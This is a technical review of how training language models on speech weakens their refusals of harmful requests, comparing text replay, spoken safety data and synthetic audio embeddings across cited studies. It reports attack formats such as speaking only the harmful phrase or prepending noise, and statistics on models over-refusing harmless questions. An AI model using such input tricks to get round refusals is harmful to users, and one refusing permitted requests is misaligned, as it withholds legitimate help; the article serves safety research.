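# Restoring refusals in speech models with spoken safety data and text replay

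## How speech training weakens refusals, and how refusals are measured

A speech model is a language model that takes spoken input directly, through an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. Developers usually build one on top of an existing text model, the backbone, which has already learned to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or self-harm. Teaching the backbone to understand speech can weaken these refusals, so that the model refuses a harmful request in writing but answers the same request spoken aloud. To counter this, developers can keep written safety examples in the speech training or add harmful requests as audio, each paired with a refusal. Critics object that both methods also make models refuse harmless questions.

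### One request through a speech model

Older voice assistants used a speech recogniser to produce a transcript and a text model to answer it. The text model only sees writing, so its refusals of written requests still apply, except where transcription errors interfere. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for abandoning this design: it discards tone of voice and speaker identity, it compounds the errors of its parts, and it is slow.

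A speech model replaces the transcript with vectors. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into extracting features from the sound, fusing them with text, and running the language model. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes one such model, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. If a user takes four seconds to ask it how to break into a neighbour's house, the recording arrives as 64,000 numbers, at 16,000 samples a second. The model first computes the energy in each frequency band 100 times a second, which gives 400 frames. The audio encoder, a neural network that began as part of the speech recogniser Whisper, turns these into 200 vectors. A connector (also called an adapter or projector) compresses the 200 vectors to 50 and maps each one into the space where the backbone, a language model with nine billion parameters, represents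 written words. The backbone processes the 50 vectors alongside any written instruction and produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Models that reply in speech add a decoder that turns the output into sound.

Whether a speech model refuses seems to depend mostly on its backbone. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured how strongly five speech models leaned towards a refusing first word ("I'm", "Sorry") over a complying one ("Sure", "Here"). They found the direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and erased it at one place at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, erasing it at the backbone's sixteenth layer lowered the lean by 7.10, more than the original average of 6.85. Erasing the matching direction at the connector lowered it by 0.013. Part of the drop at the backbone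 comes from phrasing, because the harmless requests followed templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, the drop was 1.79. The test also shows only what the first word depends on, not where the model computes a refusal. Still, in all five models the backbone mattered far more than the connector directions that Foo and Lee tried.

The same work reports that, at baseline, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all spoken harmful requests, DeSTA2.5 refused 87%, Ultravox 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 68% and Voxtral 60%, while LLaMA-Omni refused almost none. The backbones may have had different refusal rates before any speech training, so these figures alone do not measure how much that training weakened refusals.

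### The stages of speech adaptation

Speech adaptation trains a backbone to understand speech. It usually begins with speech recognition, where the target is a transcript, and moves on to spoken instructions, where the target is a useful answer. FireRedAudio's schedule shows when each part of the model is trained. Its data volumes count text tokens and audio vectors together.

| Stage | Audio encoder | Connector | Backbone | Main data | Volume |
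|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector alignment | frozen | trained | frozen | speech recognition | 180 billion |
| Encoder adaptation | trained | trained | frozen | recognition, audio understanding | 390 billion |
| Joint training | trained | trained | trained | the same, plus speech generation and plain text | 990 billion |
| Instruction training | trained | trained | trained | audio questions, speech tasks, written instructions | 511 billion |
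| Long recordings | trained | trained | trained | the previous mix, plus audio of up to an hour | 591 billion |

The connector is trained first because its weights start out random, and its noisy output could damage the two pretrained parts if they were training at the same time. Other developers unfreeze the backbone sooner or never. The iFlytek team's *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one connector-only stage, after which every part is trained. The model's later fine-tuning includes written instructions converted to speech by text-to-speech software. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal keeps its backbone frozen throughout and learns speech through low-rank adapters. According to *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (2025), Phi-4-Multimodal was trained on about two million hours of transcribed speech, then on about 100 million instruction samples.

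A low-rank adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Training changes only the small matrices. In *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotion in speech, adapters on the language decoder made up less than 0.15% of all parameters.

If the backbone and the rest of the text path stay frozen, the model answers written requests as it did before. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes the drift in text ability during its frozen stage as "strictly zero". Its developers start mixing in text, in a 1:1 ratio with audio tasks, when they unfreeze the model. Freezing the backbone does not guarantee how the model will answer spoken requests, because the vectors from the connector are new to it.

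### Why refusals fade

Most of this training is supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to reproduce a given answer to each input. Write $x_b$ for the input of example $b$ (the audio and any instruction), $y_{b,t}$ for token $t$ of the target answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{b,t} m_{b,t}\,\log p_\theta\left(y_{b,t} \mid x_b,\, y_{b,<t}\right)}{\sum_{b,t} m_{b,t}}$$

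where $m_{b,t}$ is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for everything else. Spark-Audio's developers average over target tokens in this way in pretraining, with a small smoothing term, and FireRedAudio's text loss likewise leaves out prompts and input audio.

The formula depends only on the training examples, so if none shows a refusal, a model can stop refusing without its loss rising. Researchers call the general effect catastrophic forgetting, which *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes as losing earlier knowledge while adapting to new tasks. Speech instruction sets are especially bad for refusals because they consist of requests to transcribe, translate, summarise or answer, and the right response to a spoken request is nearly always to comply. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar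 and Houmansadr, 2026) found that training on even harmless audio can make harmful answers more common. It attributes this fragility to the fact that the refusals came from text training and were never reinforced with audio safety data.

Including a few refusals in the training mix may not affect the average loss much either. If one example in a hundred is a 20-token refusal and the rest are 200-token answers, refusals supply 20 of every 19,820 target tokens, or about 0.1% of the weight in that average.

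How much a backbone forgets is measurable. Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, set speech models against their own text backbones. Each item combined a recording, a written task and an extra demand, such as answering entirely in capitals or writing at least 100 words. The speech model heard the audio, while the backbone read a transcript with labels for the speaker's gender and emotion. Scoring looked at whether the model met the demand and ignored whether it had understood the speech. With $F$ for the share of demands a model follows, the forgetting rate is

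$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{speech model}} - F_{\text{backbone}}}{F_{\text{backbone}}}$$

The speech model SALMONN followed 36.89% of the demands, compared with 74.07% for its backbone, a relative loss of 50.2%. LTU-AS lost 54.9%. DeSTA2, which was trained on answers its own backbone generated, lost only 3.57%.

SALMONN and LTU-AS both used low-rank adapters, so training only a small number of parameters does not by itself prevent forgetting. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) reports milder forgetting in speech recognition, where models trained with adapters lost less accuracy on languages they already knew than fully retrained models did, but still lost some. When Lu and colleagues reduced the strength of SALMONN's adapter at inference, its loss of instruction-following shrank to 8.1%, but its word error rate in transcription rose from 2.6% to 11.1%. The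 frozen weights still held most of the old behaviour, but the model needed the adapter that masked it to recognise speech well. These findings concern instruction-following, not safety, and a model could forget how to format an answer but keep its refusals, or lose its refusals but still format answers correctly.

The training curve is a poor guide to such losses. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned three speech recognition models on five Chinese dialects. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, two of the models ended up recognising the dialects about as well as at 10⁻⁵, but their Mandarin recognition stayed worse. The training loss only weakly reflected how far recognition had collapsed and recovered along the way. A developer who wants to know whether refusals survived has to test for them, and few publish the results. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues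 (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety evaluations for 11.

### Two rates and three input modes

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers often call it attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Some replies, such as requests for clarification, are neither compliance nor refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes these in the total but counts them as neither.

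Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. If it refuses all 200, it gets the best possible harmful-answer rate, 0%, but also the worst possible over-refusal rate, 100%. A usable model might answer 5 of the harmful requests and refuse 8 of the harmless ones, for rates of 5% and 8%. If a paper reports only that its method cut harmful answers from 40% to 5%, the model may now be refusing nearly everything, including harmless requests.

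The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Few models refuse to give a recipe, but *AOR-Bench* (2026) notes that a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process because of that one word. The most demanding test uses harmless questions that each differ from a harmful one by only a few words. Audio complicates testing further because background noise can reveal that an alarming sentence has an innocent setting.

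Requests can reach a speech model as audio only, text only, or audio with a written instruction. In the third mode, the harmful content can be in either the audio or the text. For one set of prompts in RedVox, a benchmark in five languages, volunteers read harmful content aloud and typed a short follow-up question. In another set, the harmful request was written and the audio contained only silence or noise. A model can refuse in one mode and comply in another. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared audio with text input on two models and found systematic differences in refusal. A refusal score is therefore hard to interpret unless the input mode is reported.

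### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The simplest judge is a keyword matcher, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot". It fails on answers that open with a disclaimer and then supply the instructions anyway. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword matcher labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

Most recent work has a second language model read the request and the answer and judge them by written criteria. The judge in that same paper agreed closely with a human who labelled 185 answers without seeing its verdicts (a kappa of 0.86 on harmful compliance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that such judges recognise refusals well but overrate the harm in an answer that says only "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". Judges also disagree with one another.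 *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares three judges with the ones its experiments used and finds 94–95% agreement on refusals of harmless questions but only 85–91% on whether an answer complied with a harmful one. Swapping judges changed the overall harmful-answer rate in that paper by no more than 0.65 points, though the rate was already below 3%.

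Human labels are the usual standard, but people also disagree. Savoldi and colleagues had pairs of annotators sort answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.78 when they merged the controversial and unsafe classes. Small differences between papers that use different judges should be given little weight.

A speech model can give a harmless answer because it misheard a harmful request, a problem that written tests hardly have. If it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions by talking about bath salts, most scoring will count the answer as a success. Savoldi and colleagues label such answers "safe by accident", and *SpeechGuard* (2024) similarly scores relevance separately from safety. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of fully unsafe answers among the eight models in RedVox, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were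 safe only by accident. In the example of 100 harmful requests, suppose the model gives 5 harmful answers, refuses 80 times and misunderstands 15 requests. Its harmful-answer rate is 5%, but if it had understood every request, the rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 20%. This matters when comparing a model at different stages of training, because early in speech adaptation it recognizes speech poorly and may look safe for that reason. More training could then raise its harmful-answer rate by improving its speech recognition.

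### Three positions

Parts of both remedies are already in use. The *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) trains on text-only batches after speech batches for translation and question answering to prevent forgetting, but none of that text concerns safety. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists audio safety data in the speech training data for Phi-4-Multimodal.

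Advocates of text replay would keep written safety examples in the speech training mix to reinforce the backbone's existing refusals. Others would train on spoken safety data, which pairs harmful requests in synthetic or recorded voices with refusals, because the failure occurs with spoken input. Critics of refusal fine-tuning would look for other ways to prevent harmful answers, since training a model to refuse may also make it refuse harmless questions.

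## The case for keeping text safety data in speech training

The backbone can already refuse written requests, so advocates of text replay want speech training to preserve that ability. Foo and Lee found that refusals depend far more on the backbone than on the connector, which fits this approach.

Text replay also takes little extra work, because public collections already hold thousands of harmful requests with suitable refusals. Some, such as WildJailbreak, also include harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. A developer who reuses this data does not have to choose synthetic voices, cover a range of accents or check that the speech is intelligible. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers must rebuild audio or image safety data for every new kind of input a model accepts, whereas written data stays usable.

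The argument works only if replay keeps the model refusing written requests throughout speech adaptation, and if the model treats a spoken request enough like a written one to refuse it too. There is good evidence from text models for the first condition, but the second is much less certain.

One connector design shows how the second could hold. In *SSR*, Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (2024) trained a connector to output one vector for each token of the transcript, close to the vector the backbone uses for that token in text. Their loss penalises the angle and the distance between the two vectors. If the match were perfect, a spoken request and its transcript would be the same input to the backbone, and every refusal that survived in text would also apply to speech. Real connectors are not that exact, and many are not trained to match the text vectors.

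### The mixed loss

Text replay adds a second term to the loss used in speech adaptation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}}$ be the average loss over the target tokens of the speech examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$ the same average over the written safety examples. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the safety examples count.

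Consider a batch of four speech examples and one written safety example, the ratio of speech to text that Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceTextBlender*, used on each processor. Suppose the four speech targets have 200 tokens in total and an average loss of 0.5, which means that the model gives a typical target token a probability of about 61%. The safety example is a written request for a phishing email, with a 20-token refusal as its target. Speech training has already weakened this refusal, so its average loss is 2.0, a typical probability of about 14%. With $\beta = 1$, the loss for the batch is

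$$0.5 + 1 \times 2.0 = 2.5$$

Each refusal token has a weight of 1/20 and each speech token a weight of 1/200, so a refusal token counts ten times as much. If the developer instead averaged over all 220 tokens, the refusal would have only 9% of the weight. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ with separate averages gives the same balance. Separate averages keep long answers from outweighing short refusals, but the developer must choose $\beta$.

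The training step makes the refusal more likely. Once the refusal's loss has fallen to 0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 90%, the second term has little effect until further speech training weakens the refusal again. If the safety examples were all refusals, this term would not discourage the model from refusing harmless requests too, so replay sets usually include some harmless requests with helpful answers.

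### General text in speech training

Speech developers already replay text, but they do it to protect general ability. *VoiceTextBlender* describes a speech model built on a 2.5-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. A single training stage updates the encoder and connector fully and the backbone through low-rank adapters. Written conversations make up 15% of the sampled examples, and speech recognition and translation make up about 76%. The rest are questions about recordings and written requests partly converted to speech.

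The model trained with written conversations solved 23.6% of the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K, compared with 24.8% for its backbone and 2.4% for the same model trained without them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the backbone scored 35.5%, the model trained with the text scored 34.8%, and the model trained without it scored 24.6%, which is about what guessing would give. Including the text barely affected speech recognition. The word error rate in English was 7.90% with it and 7.83% without it.

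Freezing the backbone would also avoid the loss, and according to the same paper Meta did this for Llama 3.1. But when Peng, Puvvada and colleagues froze theirs, the English word error rate rose to 9.96%, and the score on a test with questions about spoken passages fell from 0.684 to 0.121. So a developer who wants good speech understanding may have to train the backbone, and then needs something like replay to limit the loss.

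One of the VoiceTextBlender demonstrations also suggests that behaviour can carry over from text to speech. All the speech examples in training had a single turn, and only the written conversations had several, yet the finished model could hold a conversation of several turns in which the user sometimes spoke. The demonstration did not measure how reliably the model could do this, and keeping up a conversation is different from refusing a request.

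The results in *SSR* are less encouraging. After training the connector, Tan and colleagues unfroze their Llama 3 backbone and trained on speech and plain text, sampled with equal probability. The score on written MMLU questions fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. On a version with spoken questions and written answer options, it fell from 66.5% to 56.3%, although the model's speech recognition had improved. So replay protected the backbone's knowledge fairly well on written questions but much less well on spoken ones. If refusals behave the same way, a developer who tests only written requests will wrongly conclude that they have survived.

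A third recipe uses less text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Speech Understanding and Generation Using Continual Pre-training for Codec-based Speech LLM*, represent speech as discrete codes from an audio compression model. Text-only data made up 10% of training, half of it general writing and half translations. After fine-tuning, the model had a word error rate of 3.7% on the cleaner part of a standard English recognition test, compared with 5.5% for a version trained only to continue speech. However, that version was also trained without the recognition and translation tasks in the main mix, so the extra text may have contributed little to the improvement. The main results cover only speech tasks and do not show how much text ability the model kept.

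These three papers show that speech training can accommodate 10% to 50% text, and that in at least one case the text prevented a collapse in general ability, but none of them tests refusals.

### Replayed refusals in text models

The evidence on refusals themselves comes from text-only models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row, each with 5,000 examples: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In the replay runs, every task's training data included the same 500 safety examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

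They compared two ways of learning from these 500 examples. Supervised replay is the mixed loss above, with $\beta = 1$. Distillation ignores the written answers as targets and penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\overline{(z_\theta - z_0)^2}$$

where $z_\theta$ are the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token on the safety examples, $z_0$ are the scores that the original model gave, and the bar is an average. The table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard both consist of harmless requests that look harmful, and OR-Bench-Hard is the more difficult of the two.

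| Model | Training | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none (original) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | none (original) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
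| Llama | tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Replay clearly prevented the loss of refusals here, and scores on the three tasks hardly changed. But supervised replay made Mistral far more cautious than the original model, even though the 500 examples included only harmful requests that the original already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. Distillation is closer to what advocates describe, which is keeping the backbone's existing refusals. But it also keeps the backbone's faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

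The balance of harmful and harmless requests in the safety data also matters. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained Mistral with equal numbers of each. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 points lower than with the original mix, and the harmful-answer rate was 1 to 6 points higher. All of these rates come from automated judges, and no humans checked the judges for errors.

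Supervised replay may also change how a model produces refusals. In Llama, erasing the internal direction associated with refusal removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Refusals after supervised replay may therefore depend on another direction or another layer. If so, speech might affect them differently from the original refusals, but the study included no speech and could not test this.

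In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared replay with methods that store no safety data. They first trained Llama 2 7B for safety on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, then fine-tuned it separately on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Ordinary fine-tuning left harmful-answer rates of 66.0%, 6.2% and 46.4%, respectively. Distillation on stored safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the task data, reduced all three rates to 0.7% or less. Accuracy on the mathematics task was 22.0% with distillation and 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

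Storing refusals worked best, and the alternatives without stored data gave mixed results. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety training, still left a harmful-answer rate of 44.8% after the mathematics task. A different method did work, holding that rate to 2.7% by keeping the model's internal activations on the task data close to those of the safe model.

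Distillation looks much more effective in this study than in the work on Mistral, probably because the starting models differed. Alssum and colleagues began with a model that had just been through safety training, whereas Mistral answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. But in runs where a tenth of the user's data was harmful, their distilled models also refused between 9% and 16% of harmless test requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not report over-refusal for the runs with only harmless data, which are more similar to speech adaptation.

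Both studies involve far less training than a speech model goes through. A few hundred safety examples made up a meaningful share of a 5,000-example task, but in a speech mix of many millions of examples, they would either be a tiny fraction or be repeated so often that the model might memorise them. Speech adaptation also introduces a new kind of input, whereas these tasks used only text.

### Targets written by the backbone

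Two variants start from text and try to connect it more directly to audio. In the first, the backbone generates the training targets. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*. They turned each recording's labels into a written description containing the words spoken, their timing and details such as the speaker's emotion. They gave this description and a written prompt to the backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, and saved its answer. They then trained the speech model to give the same answer when it received the recording in place of the description.

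If a recording contains a harmful request and the backbone refuses the written version, that refusal becomes the training target for the audio. No one has to write the refusal, and it is in the backbone's own words. Answers from people or other models would also train the speech model to imitate their style, and Lu, Chen and colleagues argue that this imitation gradually overwrites what the backbone knew. They built about five million examples from 7,000 hours of audio, and the finished model followed written formatting instructions as well as its backbone did.

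The model also refuses harmful requests well. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* reports a score of 98.27 out of 100 on harmful requests in synthetic speech from the benchmark VoiceBench, compared with 98.08 for a system that passed a transcript to the same backbone. Foo and Lee report a lower figure for this model, 87%, on a different set of requests.

However, the high score is weak evidence for self-written targets. The backbone was frozen throughout, so training could not weaken its refusals of written requests. When the model detects speech, it also runs a speech recogniser and gives the backbone the transcript along with the audio vectors, so the backbone could have refused based on the transcript. Since the recordings came from public collections of speech, environmental sounds and music, few of the five million targets are likely to have been refusals of harmful requests.

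### Synthetic audio embeddings

The second variant, *SEA*, converts written safety data into input that the backbone processes as audio, without producing any sound. A text model first replaces the harmful phrase in a written request with "this activity" or "this product". The method then searches for an embedding, a set of vectors like those the audio encoder outputs, that the speech model interprets as containing the missing phrase.

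The search starts from the encoder's output for silence. With every weight of the speech model frozen, it adjusts the embedding $E$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, E)$$

Here $x_1$ is a question about what the input contains, and $y_1$ is an answer that names the harmful activity or product. The second pair, $x_2$ and $y_2$, is a question and answer about style, added for variety. For Qwen2-Audio, a speech model from Alibaba, producing each embedding took 12 seconds on one consumer graphics card and succeeded for 98% of requests. The developer then trains the model on the embedding, the altered request and the original refusal.

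Lu, Peng and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on written safety data. Both versions used the same 3,000 examples, 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless. The table gives the harmful-answer rates after supervised fine-tuning. In the last two columns, a synthetic voice spoke only the harmful phrase, and the rest of the request was written.

| Qwen2-Audio | All written | All spoken | Harmful phrase spoken | The same, after three seconds of noise |
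|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.66% | 7.70% | 24.06% | 34.31% |
| Trained on text | 5.05% | 4.82% | 21.40% | 16.45% |
| Trained on synthetic embeddings | 3.31% | 2.24% | 1.73% | 1.77% |

Training on text safety data cut harmful answers to written requests by about two thirds and to fully spoken ones by over a third. This gives some support to the idea that refusals learned from text carry over to speech, although the rate for spoken requests was low before training, perhaps because the model misheard some of them. In other requests, only the harmful phrase was spoken, and the written part looked harmless because it asked only for the steps of an activity named in the audio. Text training made little difference to these unless noise came before the phrase.

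Training on synthetic embeddings nearly eliminated harmful answers when an innocent written request was paired with a harmful phrase in the audio, probably partly because the training examples used the same format. The model's score on a general test of speech chat fell from 5.47 to 4.87 after this training, but was 5.58 after text training. The main results do not include an over-refusal rate, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the safer model would refuse.

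The run trained on text comes closest to testing text replay in a speech model, but it took place after speech adaptation had finished, so it shows what written safety data can repair but not whether the same data would have prevented the damage. A direct test would adapt one backbone to speech twice, with and without written safety examples in the mix, and compare refusals of written, spoken and mixed requests, along with over-refusal. A search of papers since June 2025 found no such test, and its absence is the main gap in the case for text replay.

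## The case for training on spoken harmful requests

Text replay protects against spoken requests only if refusals learned from text carry over to speech. Advocates of spoken safety data want to avoid relying on this. They argue that a speech model will receive harmful requests as audio, so developers should use audio to teach it to refuse them. Training on recordings adjusts the model along the path that a harmful recording will take, through the connector and into the backbone.

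Roh and colleagues attribute the fragility of refusals of spoken requests to text-only safety training. They also suggest that training on harmless recordings weakens these refusals by teaching the model to comply. Some of the recordings have vectors close to those of harmful requests, and since no training example with a nearby vector shows a refusal, the model learns to comply with the harmful requests too. Training on spoken harmful requests paired with refusals would supply the missing examples.

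Their experiments partly fit this account. When they fine-tuned the speech model Kimi-Audio on a random quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions, the rate at which it gave harmful answers to spoken requests rose only from 4.62% to 5.38%. When they used the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests, the rate rose to 87.12%.

They also trained two models on written transcripts of such questions and compared the results with training on the audio. In Audio Flamingo 3, the audio raised the harmful-answer rate on spoken requests from 7.69% to 20.19%, whereas the transcripts lowered it to 2.12%. The internal signal associated with refusal collapsed in the model's later layers after training on audio, but not after training on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the transcripts raised the rate more than the audio did, from 0.19% to 16.35%, compared with 9.42% for the audio.

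The input mode of the training data can determine whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, but which mode weakens refusals more depends on the model. Roh and colleagues did not train on spoken refusals, so their results support this explanation for lost refusals more than they support spoken safety data as a fix. They found that a written system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the compliance rate close to zero on the same test. The models seem to have kept the ability to refuse, and a developer might be able to restore refusals without any audio data.

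Audio can also weaken refusals even when it contains no harmful words. Savoldi and colleagues gave eight models the same written harmful requests with and without a recording of silence or noise. In most of the open models, adding the recording made harmful or controversial answers more common, by up to 20 percentage points in Voxtral. Speaking the harmful content generally raised the rate further. After adjusting for model, language and type of harm, they estimated that the odds of a harmful or controversial answer to a purely written request were 0.38 times the odds when the harmful part was spoken. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), however, found that plain refusals carried over to speech with little loss.

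### From a written request to a training example

Suppose a developer wants to turn the written question "What are the methods to launder money?" into spoken safety data.

The question usually came from an existing text collection. For *SpeechGuard*, a team at Amazon used the safety data of Moss, an open language model. Microsoft converted the safety sets it had already built for its text model Phi-4-Mini to speech. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, those sets combined modified public data, in-house data and new examples aimed at weaknesses found by a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful output). Microsoft machine-translated the sets into the model's other main languages.

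Next, the developer removes requests that are not clearly harmful, because the model should not learn to refuse them. Amazon's team filtered its test questions this way, keeping the 180 out of 390 that two leading language models both declined to answer. A second filter removes text that does not work when read aloud, such as a table or a block of code. Microsoft used this kind of filter to choose its spoken questions about images.

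Text-to-speech software then reads the question aloud. Human recordings would sound more natural, but they are hard to collect. Savoldi and colleagues collected 135 minutes of harmful and stereotyping requests from 52 volunteers, all researchers. Only half agreed to a public release. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and more than half felt more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it than when they wrote it. Some also had trouble finding a private place to record. Amazon's synthetic training set contains 150 hours of audio, almost 70 times as much as these volunteers recorded.

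Training on synthetic speech could also teach a model to refuse a TTS system's voice instead of harmful content, if that system voiced every harmful request while the harmless ones were recordings of people. Roh and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their study. One TTS system produced all of their harmful test requests, so harmless recordings that sounded "close" to harmful ones may just have sounded like that system. Amazon's team avoided the training problem by voicing harmful and harmless requests with the same software.

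The developer should also check that the recording still contains the right words. For its spoken questions about images, Microsoft ran a speech recogniser on each synthetic recording and compared the transcript with the original text. The word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the original. Microsoft used this rate to filter out poor recordings.

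This check is less reliable for harmful requests, because often a single word makes the request harmful. If "launder" comes out sounding like "lend", only one of the seven words is wrong, an error rate of 14%. A filter that tolerates 20% would keep the recording, which now sounds like a question about lending money. Training on it with a refusal would teach the model to refuse a harmless question. This confusion is realistic, since one of the sample answers in *SpeechGuard* responds to the laundering question by explaining that lending money is a complex process. A developer could guard against such errors by requiring the recogniser to get the harmful words exactly right.

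The target answer for a spoken harmful request can be the refusal paired with the written version. A backbone that already refuses such requests can also generate the target answer, as in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Microsoft generated answers to some of its general spoken questions this way.

The mix also needs harmless spoken instructions with helpful answers. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the spoken examples have refusals as targets, and the model cannot yet tell harmful speech from harmless speech. If it refuses every recording with probability $r$, its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is

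$$-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r)$$

which is lowest when $r=q$. If every spoken example were a refusal, the best strategy would be to refuse all speech. If a quarter were refusals, the model would do best to refuse a quarter of the time at first, and could reduce its loss further only by learning which requests are harmful. Harmless speech therefore gives the model a reason to attend to the content. It does not guarantee that the model draws the line in the right place, especially for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

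After that, the examples enter ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss as the other spoken instructions.

### Amazon's SpeechGuard models

*SpeechGuard*, from 2024, is an early example of the whole pipeline. Amazon's team made 160,000 pairs of spoken requests and written answers by combining the Moss safety data with general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The audio totals 150 hours, or about 3.4 seconds per request. Later experiments have used only about four hours of spoken safety data.

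The team built its models on two backbones, Flan-T5-XL with three billion parameters and Mistral-7B with seven billion. It froze the backbones and the audio encoder. In the first stage, it trained a small connector on 2,500 hours of speech recognition data. In the second, it used the 160,000 pairs to continue training the connector and to train low-rank adapters in the backbone. The Mistral version had about 66 million trainable parameters.

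For the safety test, 15 speakers of American English read the 180 harmful questions. The team prepared each question at two sampling rates, which gave 360 recordings. To test helpfulness, the team used 100 harmless questions in the same synthetic voice as the training data. Claude 2.1, a language model, judged whether each answer to a harmful question was safe and relevant, and whether each answer to a harmless one was helpful. The researchers chose Claude's instructions by checking its judgments against 100 answers they had labelled themselves.

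The table gives the results for Mistral. "Text-tuned" means the team first fine-tuned the backbone on the written form of the same data.

| Model | Test input | Safe | Safe and relevant | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | text | 3.9% | 3.9% | 83% |
| Text-tuned Mistral | text | 63.9% | 63.9% | 88% |
| Speech model on Mistral, no recognition stage | speech | 63.1% | 60.8% | 55% |
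| Speech model on Mistral | speech | 81.4% | 81.1% | 79% |
| Speech model on text-tuned Mistral | speech | 84.2% | 83.9% | 81% |

Before any of this training, Mistral gave safe answers to only 3.9% of the harmful questions and Flan-T5 to 2.2%. Spoken safety data therefore added refusals that these backbones had lacked, rather than restoring refusals that speech adaptation had weakened. That is impressive for a method that left the backbone's own weights unchanged. The speech model built on text-tuned Mistral comes closer to restoration, because its backbone already refused many written requests. But Amazon's team did not train a version of it without spoken safety data, so it is unknown how many refusals speech adaptation alone would have removed.

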